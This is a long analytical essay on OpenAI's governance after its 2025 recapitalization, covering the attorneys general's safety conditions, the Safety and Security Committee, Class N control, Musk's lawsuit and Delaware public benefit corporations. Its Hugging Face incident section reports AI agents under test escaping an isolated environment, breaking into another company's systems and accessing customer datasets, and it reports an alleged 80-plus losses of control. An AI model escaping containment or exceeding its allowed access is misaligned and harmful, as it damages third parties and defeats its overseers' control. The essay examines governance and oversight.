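Selling stock would reduce both problems. If the Foundation sold half its shares and bought government bonds, the same fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $6.5 billion instead of $13 billion, and the bonds would survive a disaster at the company. It would keep control through its special class of stock. But it would give up half of its gains from any great success, and the prospect of those gains was OpenAI's main answer to critics of the price. A large sale by the controlling shareholder could also push the share price down, and most of the Foundation directors who would have to approve it also sit on the company's board.

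## The safety conditions attached to OpenAI's recapitalization

Before allowing OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over price and obtained about twenty commitments. Several of these specify who may hold back a model and on what grounds. This seems to be the only time that charity regulators have written safety requirements into an AI company's governance.

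The charity's mission gave the two officials grounds to intervene on safety. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", as MLex (2025) reported.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms in a six-page agreement between Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit. The company isn't a party, so the agreement affects it mainly through the nonprofit, which controls it. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, but the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice published a list of its main terms, which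 closely match California's.

### Leaving money out of safety decisions

The directors of a public benefit corporation normally decide for themselves how to weigh the interests of stockholders and the public (Claims Journal, 2026). But the attorneys general required a provision in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation under which directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

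In the earlier example of a repair that cost $300 million in profit, ordinary directors could weigh the money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the money. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, under the wording they must also ignore what a delay would do to its endowment. Delaware law lets a certificate of incorporation limit what a board may do, so the provision should help directors if stockholders sue over a delay. The stockholders would probably have to argue that the decision wasn't about safety or security at all.

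Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the rule in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but regretted that it doesn't expressly cover other decisions in which profit could conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. It's also unclear how the rule applies to budgets. If the directors moved a tenth of the company's computing power from safety research to a new product, they could classify that as a safety decision, which would require them to disregard revenue, or as an ordinary business decision, which would not.

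OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. This is not the same as safety. A director could sincerely believe that a delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients or let a less careful competitor get ahead. The rule allows both arguments because they concern the mission, so directors who must set profit aside can still favor moving quickly to stay ahead of competitors.

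This makes the wording of the mission more important than it would be at another company. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners, says that OpenAI quietly dropped safety from its mission during the restructuring. It relies on Fortune (2026), which traced the mission through OpenAI's filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told the magazine that boards whose missions don't mention safety would be hard to hold accountable for it.

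The change is smaller than the campaigners suggest. Some of OpenAI's earlier tax filings included the word "safely" in the mission statement, but its 2018 charter already described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the first ten months after the recapitalization and found no public change. OpenAI still describes the mission online as requiring it to advance AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact" together.

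Ebrahim's point about accountability still holds, though. A director legally required to consider only the mission has to work out for herself that it includes safety. The law scholar Maroussia Lévesque observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that the leading AI companies all purport to benefit humanity, and one of them, Google DeepMind, belongs to an ordinary corporation.

OpenAI's 2018 charter is more specific, and the memorandum requires the company to publish it as the principles for carrying out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that came close to building AGI first. This is one of the few commitments by any developer to stop its own work. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and argues that it would have to be there to bind the company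 legally. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as less concerned with AGI and more with present-day politics. The charter remained on OpenAI's website.

### A committee that can halt a release

The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the company's. It oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. It can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions.

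The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are broader than the veto that the Redlands hospital group had over its surgery center, because the SSC can also order repairs or more tests on a model already on sale.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he may attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and he receives whatever information the directors receive about safety. The charity that lost its exemption in the IRS's 1998 ruling had no such arrangement.

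Some parts of the design are weaker. The nonprofit's board set the committee's powers in a September 2024 decision that OpenAI hasn't published, and the board can reduce them after giving Bonta advance notice. The contract with the company is also private, and the company and the nonprofit can amend it if they promptly send Bonta the amendment, possibly after making it. Only the chair has to stay off the company's board, so the other members could be company directors and still outvote him.

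The best evidence so far that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or data had delayed a model in practice. He also said that nobody had pushed back. St. David's could not show as much use of its powers over the Austin hospitals.

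This evidence is still weak. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee also predates the recapitalization, so either delay may have happened before the attorneys general imposed their conditions. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that had little effect on its business.

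Not For Private Gain's main criticism in 2026 is about staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them supervise the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down its oversight role.

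Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the people, technology and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the cause is probably not a lack of legal power. Either the nonprofit has asked for help and hasn't announced it, or its directors haven't thought help was necessary.

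### Class N stock and a public offering

The nonprofit controls the company through Class N stock, which only the nonprofit holds. This stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the company's mission or governance guidelines, sell most of its business, issue more Class N stock, or weaken that stock's rights.

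The power to remove directors isn't exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, holders of two-thirds of the company's stock can also remove a director, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a nine-member board, the limit would be three directors.

If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% isn't enough by itself to block a vote to remove a director. The other stockholders have 74% of the votes, and about nine-tenths of those would be needed to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If the Foundation sold half its shares, the others would have 87%, and a little more than three-quarters of those votes would be enough. Selling stock to protect the endowment would therefore make it easier for investors to remove a director they considered too cautious. The Foundation could appoint an equally cautious replacement,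 but the removal would still be a warning to the other directors.

| Decision | Who makes it | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | Foundation's board | None |
| Remove a company director | Foundation's board, or two-thirds of stockholders within the yearly limit | None |
| Halt a release | SSC | None |
| Reduce the SSC's authority | Foundation's board | In advance, with no fixed period |
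| Change the company's mission or weaken Class N rights | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days |
| List shares and leave Class N as it is | The company | None |

The memorandum does not end the Class N rights if the company completes its planned stock market listing, so they should survive unless somebody changes them. But it leaves the decision to give up Class N stock, "if ever", to the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will continue after a listing.

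Investors will presumably pay less for shares in a company if a charity can stop it from releasing its best product, and the company's bankers can estimate how much less. The directors might then learn that giving up Class N would raise the share price by, say, 8%, which would add about $10 billion to a $130 billion stake. The rule against considering money should apply to that choice if it counts as a safety and security issue, but nobody has settled whether it does.

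Jennings's review of the recapitalization took more than a year, but Bonta would get only 21 days' notice of a change to Class N rights. That period doesn't start until the notice includes all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade the nonprofit or go to court.

Two campaigns want regulators to act earlier. Economic Security Project, part of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, has asked Bonta to consider, before any offering, whether the Foundation's governance provides enough independent oversight. The coalition has also written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock offerings. Bracy argues that investors should know that the Foundation has sole authority over safety and security decisions and that the company's certificate doesn't define those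 decisions. Better disclosure would help safety a little, since investors who knew about the committee when they bought their shares would have less reason to feel cheated by a delay.

### Nine directors on both boards

Both attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and notes that it came during the uproar over OpenAI's safety practices.

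California's clause refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". Read strictly, that could have required someone already on both boards to leave the company's board. Delaware asked only for two directors who serve solely on the nonprofit's board, and even the critics accept that Christiano's appointment met that requirement. However, the memorandum guarantees only the committee's chair a place at the company's meetings, so Christiano has no similar right to observe them.

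The remaining nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards. This overlap has some benefit, because a charity would find it hard to supervise a company that its directors never saw from the inside. But when the committee and the company disagree, most of the people who could support the committee are also responsible for the company's results. OpenAI must train these directors every year in their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

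The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board judge whether a director's other interests compromise that independence. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board meets a narrow test of independence. But according to Not For Private Gain, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. These ties don't prove that anyone put a customer or an investment ahead of safety, but they make it harder to treat the nine directors who sit on both boards as a neutral check on the company.

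### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, nine months after the recapitalization, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for cybersecurity skills had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that five customer datasets were accessed. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face reported the attack.

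The decisions before the attack matter most for governance. Not For Private Gain lists several from OpenAI's technical report. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". In early July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's tools for monitoring its models' reasoning weren't running on these tests.

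These decisions were surely about safety and security, so the company should have made them without regard to profit. No public evidence shows that it based any of them on profit. The staff may have misjudged the danger, and the mission-only rule can't prevent mistakes. The rule covers directors, but the people who decided to continue were probably employees several levels below them.

It isn't known whether the SSC heard about the warning signs. Either it did and let the tests continue, or its right to information failed when it was most needed. The wording of the memorandum suggests how that right could have failed. Kolter is entitled to whatever the company's board receives, so if managers never told that board about the June activity, the clause didn't entitle him to hear about it. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had a similar difficulty.

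The committee's clearest power, halting a release, also comes too late to prevent harm during testing, which is when these models did their damage. The committee oversees development as well, so it could have ordered a pause if it had known. Whether OpenAI must ask for approval before a dangerous internal test depends on the unpublished contract.

OpenAI's written safety rules have a similar gap. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that models need at each level of risk, covers models in internal use. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with European rules. This framework applies mostly to models that outsiders can use, and OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks it. Its legal exposure is therefore greatest for a kind of model that wasn't involved here.

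OpenAI did slow down after the incident. In August it announced new safeguards, paused some training and testing of Astra, a model in development with very strong hacking abilities, and said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's announcements don't show whether the committee ordered any of this restraint or the company's managers chose it themselves. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four outside organizations that will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. The memorandum doesn't require these assessments.

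The incident shows that a committee with strong formal powers may play no visible part in important decisions if those decisions never reach it. But one incident can't prove that the governance failed. Developers without such conditions had similar incidents that summer, and outsiders would never hear about a dangerous test that the committee had quietly stopped.

### The annual report and California's lawsuit

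The memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission, and such a report might have answered some of these questions. OpenAI had published none when the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments in September 2026. The first anniversary of the recapitalization was October 28, and no report appears to have been published by early December. The clause sets no exact date and doesn't require the company to mention the SSC. The coalition wants the report to cover when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and how it learned of the incidents.

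Bonta can also get information privately. The company's senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. After the Hugging Face attack, he opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

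Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta's office accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

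OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

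If Bonta proves his allegations, it will be hard to believe that the company considered only its mission when it made safety decisions. But he sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses whether or not a charity controls them. The memorandum gave him meetings and notices. To seek documents, penalties and a court order, he used the powers he has over any company in the state.

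### Who decides, and who pays

Of the four questions about incentives, the conditions deal almost entirely with who can replace the decision-makers. They let the Foundation choose the company's directors and let the SSC overrule the company on releases. They also specify which reasons both groups must ignore.

The safety conditions don't change who receives the surplus. Investors, employees and the Foundation still gain in proportion to their shares when the company does well, and the rule against considering those gains applies to directors, not employees. For example, an engineer who owns $5 million in stock and finds a flaw the week before a release has no duty under the memorandum to put the mission first.

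The memorandum also does not require OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face and its customers, who bore part of the cost of the July attack. Bonta's suit could make OpenAI bear a little more of the cost of harm. He asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. A court might instead count violations by, for example, the number of people OpenAI misled. His request that OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations could cost it far more.

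The memorandum's most important omission concerns future funding. It doesn't prevent the company from again accepting refund terms like those investors obtained in October 2024, which helped bring about the recapitalization. Borrowing also isn't on the list of actions that need the Foundation's approval.

Suppose the company borrows $20 billion to build data centers and agrees to pay the lender a $1 billion penalty if it doesn't release its next model by June. The directors could treat the loan as an ordinary business decision and weigh stockholders' interests in approving it. If the model turns out in May to be dangerous, the SSC can halt the release and must ignore the penalty. The company would still have to pay, and its managers would remember the penalty when they decided what to tell the committee about the following model.

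## Who can enforce a charity's purpose

When a charity drifts from its purpose, the people it exists to help usually can't take it to court. The IRS and the state attorney general can act, and so can directors and donors in narrower circumstances. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued it as a donor. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long.

### What the IRS can do

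The heaviest penalty the IRS can impose on a charity is revoking its tax exemption. For the OpenAI Foundation, revocation would mainly mean a tax bill. If it sold $10 billion of stock that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate rate. OpenAI's for-profit company already pays corporate tax, so it would lose nothing directly. The Foundation would still appoint the company's directors, because that power comes from its Class N stock, not tax law.

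The tax on excess benefits falls on individuals, and it doesn't apply to decisions such as canceling a safety test. An insider who receives more than their services were worth owes 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't repay it in time. A manager who knowingly approved the deal owes 10% of the excess, up to $20,000. A charity's director who took $3 million for work worth $1 million would therefore owe $500,000 and have to return the extra $2 million.

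It would also be hard to apply to OpenAI's founders. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But the IRS would have to show that the stake was too generous when he received it, and OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit.

The IRS has few people to oversee more than a million charities, and it examines fewer than one in a hundred of the returns that exempt organizations file. Federal law generally forbids it to disclose an audit, so outsiders learn of one only if the organization reveals it or the dispute reaches a court, as it did with St. David's. The IRS's best-known decision about OpenAI is its 2016 recognition of the organization as a charity. If the agency has examined OpenAI since then and found nothing wrong, the public probably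 wouldn't know.

### Attorneys general, directors and everyone else

Attorneys general enforce charitable purposes on the public's behalf. OpenAI answers to two of them, because it is a Delaware nonprofit that operates in California.

In a charitable trust, somebody holds property for a charitable purpose. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce such a trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the California Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as trustees. The court saw practical problems in relying on one official, but it also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, reviewed this history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

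OpenAI shows the problem with letting beneficiaries sue. Its purpose is to benefit all of humanity, so about eight billion people would qualify, and they might make conflicting demands, such as releasing a medical model sooner or delaying it. People can still sue over their own injuries. Hugging Face could presumably sue over the July 2026 attack on its systems, but it couldn't ask a judge to make OpenAI follow its charter. Suits over tax exemptions also face the problem of who is personally affected. The patients who challenged the hospital rules in the 1970s had no standing, while the Princeton residents got further because the university's exemption affected their own property tax bills.

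Directors know the most about a charity and have a clearer right to sue, but they can lose that right when they leave the board. Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, so Gonzalez Rogers held that his standing could come only from an interest in the charity's assets. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left the board after Altman's return in 2023, would have faced the same obstacle.

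Donors are the group whose right to sue is most disputed. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, said that the person who creates a charitable trust can't sue to enforce it. The 2012 edition says that this person can. A California appeals court had already moved that way in 2005, when it let a donor's suit proceed against the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and said that the university hadn't appointed a qualified person.

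### What Musk said he had paid for

Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and spent $12.7 million on OpenAI's office rent until September 2020. He first sued in state court in March 2024 and moved to federal court that August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring during the case but offered a quick trial on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust (Fortune, 2025).

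Only four of Musk's original 26 claims against OpenAI were still set for trial in April 2026, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). He dropped two claims of fraud days before it began, as AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records. The two that remained were:

- **Breach of charitable trust:** that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had taken gifts meant for an open, nonprofit laboratory and used them to build a closed, profit-making one.
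- **Unjust enrichment:** that they had kept benefits at his expense that they ought to give back.

Musk's third claim was that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted the defendants to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to him, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his gifts, about 3,500 times the amount he had given.

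OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that a donor can't enforce a trust and that Musk had given up any rights by paying through intermediaries. Most of the money had come from donor-advised funds, accounts that a sponsoring charity legally owns and from which the donor can only recommend grants. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She thought a large share of charitable trusts would go unenforced if donors lost their rights by giving through an intermediary.

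OpenAI also argued that Musk's gifts had no specific purpose. A gift for a hospital's general use doesn't create a trust, but a gift for its medical research does. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI denied that any formal founding agreement existed, and its 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him. The judge left the question for trial.

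Neither of Musk's conditions was about safety. If he had won on the promise of openness, OpenAI might have had to publish models that a cautious developer would withhold, as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2 in 2019. Founders who want a court to protect safety would have to include safety terms in a written gift agreement, perhaps requiring the charity to test each model before release.

### The founders' motives

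The most quoted evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, while the founders argued over who would run a for-profit version of OpenAI, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he and Altman told Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that he couldn't honestly say so, because if they became a benefit corporation three months later "it was a lie". He also thought it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Days later he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions".

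Musk's lawyers treated the notes as proof of deceit. OpenAI's side said that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that the dispute was about Musk's demand for control. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Altman and Brockman testified that Musk stopped the funding when they refused him control, then tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla. The judge's order confirms that he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow".

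Both accounts can be true. Brockman's notes are good evidence that he wanted to be rich and felt uneasy about misleading Musk, but they date from five years before ChatGPT and don't show that he would have released an unsafe model for money.

Musk wasn't a disinterested guardian of the charity either. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) reports that Musk had OpenAI scientists work at Tesla, which didn't reimburse OpenAI. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told TechCrunch that this wouldn't be legal. Musk co-chaired the charity until 2018, so free labor for his own company looks a lot like inurement. In 2023 he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyer in court that, despite the risks of AI, Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" (Fortune, 2026).

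### A plan to reduce "private benefit risk"

The plans for restructuring OpenAI that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022 bear more directly on charity law. One stated aim was to "[r]emove Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

The reasoning is easy to infer from the hospital ventures, which put charities' exemptions at risk because the business's conduct counted as the charity's own. That is much less likely if the charity is only a passive shareholder. A rule meant to keep charities from serving private interests therefore gave OpenAI a reason to end the charity's power over the company, including its power to stop a release. The plan didn't go ahead in that form, and the document doesn't show how much tax law mattered compared with the wish to raise money.

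The order also settles some of the uncertainty about the profit caps. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. These add up to $92 billion, matching the target in its planning documents. The $60 billion limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, as the press had reported.

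Altman wrote to Musk in March 2019 that investors knew they "should never expect a profit". That could be literally true, because a cap limits returns without predicting them. But the nonprofit would receive its residual share only after other returns had passed $250 billion, and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details.

### Experts on what charities normally do

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as Musk's expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reported that his testimony focused on the customary practices of nonprofits, and Local News Matters reported his view that OpenAI's and Altman's conduct was inconsistent with those practices.

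OpenAI answered with three experts, including the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel. According to AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand*, he testified that for-profit affiliates are "very much the norm" for large nonprofits and are often much bigger than their parents, and gave Mozilla as an example.

Hemel was right that a charity may own a large business, as decades of tax rulings confirm. But Mozilla is a weak comparison because its foundation owned the whole subsidiary. OpenAI had promised investors a share of the profits, and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the charity. The useful question was whether the charity still supervised the company after the move. McCauley testified that doubts about this were growing on the board just as AI safety was about to become more important. The custom of charities owning subsidiaries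 wouldn't resolve those doubts, and neither would the defense's point that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. That figure bears on whether the charity received a fair price, but Musk's complaint was about its purpose.

The trial included little about AI's dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk that a "winner take all" race over AI threatened humanity (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). But the judge had properly warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by such questions, because the case was about gifts and promises. As a result, three weeks of testimony on whether OpenAI had kept its mission barely touched on whether its models were safe, except for Zico Kolter's testimony about the delayed models.

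### When the three years began

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, with nine jurors who would advise the judge on the facts before she decided the case. The verdict form began with whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Under California law, the period begins when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it, so the two sides argued about what Musk knew and when.

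He had filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024. The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 5, 2021 for the first claim and August 5, 2022 for the second. The cut-off date for the third claim was November 14, 2021.

| Date | What OpenAI pointed to | Musk's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | He suspected that the founders were swindling him and stopped his quarterly gifts | Altman and Brockman reassured him, and he kept paying the rent |
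| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company, and he didn't reply | OpenAI was changing gradually, and he couldn't see how far it would go |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the company | The announcement hid the size of the cap and the transfer of staff and technology |
| September 2020 | He wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | Altman reassured him again |
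| January 2023 | Nothing; this was within the period | Microsoft's $10 billion investment revealed or completed the breach |

Musk testified that he came to distrust the founders "by degrees" (Courthouse News, *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*) and that by late 2022 he feared Altman was trying to steal the charity (PBS). His side also argued that the 2023 investment removed the profit caps, but the agreement kept a cap that would rise each year, and OpenAI dropped the caps only in 2025.

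The September 2020 post was probably his worst problem. The Mendocino Voice reported that Microsoft's lawyer got him to confirm he had written it, established that its date was outside the time limit, and asked nothing further.

Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because both sides had evidence for their dates and a jury should weigh it. On May 18 the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that all the claims were filed too late. They did not reach the later questions on the form. The judge adopted their finding at once and dismissed the case, saying a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

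No court has decided whether OpenAI violated its charitable purpose. The jury in Musk's lawsuit found that he had known enough to sue earlier and didn't. It made no finding about OpenAI's mission and did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, nonetheless called the verdict substantive and said the jury had found that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit.

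### The appeal

On the day of the verdict, Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the result a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. His companies' separate suit against OpenAI, which goes to a jury in Texas in March 2027, is about competition, not charity, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng).

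Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings unless they are clearly wrong. Musk would have a better chance if he showed that the judge had misstated the law on when the limitations period begins. Even then, he would probably win only a new trial, where he would still have to prove that the trust existed.

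The ruling against Musk doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial judge, although he says he is appealing because it sets a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He lost because the jurors thought he had noticed the alleged looting too long before he sued. The time limit starts only when a donor should have noticed, so a charity that conceals its looting doesn't benefit from it.

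### What the time limits reward

Donors may still have run out of time to sue before the harm became easier to argue. If the three-year period began with the March 2019 announcement, it ended in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. A donor who sued by then would have been challenging a company that its charity fully controlled and that had never paid its investors anything, and many judges would have wondered what the harm was.

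A laboratory could move its staff into a company in the first year, take investors in the third, and weaken its safety committee in the eighth. A donor might have a new claim over the weakened committee, but the laboratory would answer that the real change had happened long before and that it had already spent the gift. OpenAI made much the same argument in its defense. Its need for money adequately explains why it changed in stages, without any plan to outlast its donors. The rule also has the benefit of rewarding a charity for telling donors what it is doing. Altman's messages to Musk in 2018 and 2019, which Musk left unanswered, turned out to be valuable protection.

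Attorneys general have longer to sue, and California's has ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, so a claim about the 2019 transfer could have lasted until 2029. The California attorney general got more by acting before the next transaction closed. OpenAI wanted to complete its recapitalization, and some investors could demand their money back if it didn't. He and his Delaware counterpart could therefore obtain a say over safety for the charity without proving that anyone had broken the law. Musk had not asked for anything like this in his suit.

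This bargaining power mostly ends when the deal closes, and the memorandum gives Bonta no veto over OpenAI's stock market listing, its next large transaction.

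## Public benefit corporations without a controlling charity

Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of stock in November 2026, a record for a public offering, without needing an attorney general's consent. No charity owns or controls the company, so nobody had to value charitable assets or decide whether a charitable purpose had survived. The IRS has no reason to consider whether selling access to Claude is too commercial, because Anthropic claims no exemption and its investors can't deduct the cost of their shares.

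A developer that starts as a for-profit company and wants a public mission depends mainly on corporate law. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware created the form in 2013 and loosened some of its rules in 2020.

### What Delaware requires

A PBC must name its specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' returns and consider the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these.

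Suppose the seven directors of a PBC learn that a finished model has a flaw that would cost $300 million in profit to repair. They read the test results, question the engineers and vote four to three to release it anyway. The statute protects that decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't do something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Under the same conditions, it would also protect a four-to-three vote for the repair. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide a safety question.

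Directors of an ordinary corporation can usually delay a product too, because judges rarely second-guess business decisions and a disaster would hurt stockholders. The PBC form makes more difference when the public benefit plainly costs stockholders money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

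The people affected by a PBC's conduct can't sue its directors for balancing badly, because the directors owe them no duty under the statute. Owning the company's stock doesn't in itself give a director a conflict of interest. A company can also exempt its directors from damages for poor balancing, so a successful plaintiff might get only a court order.

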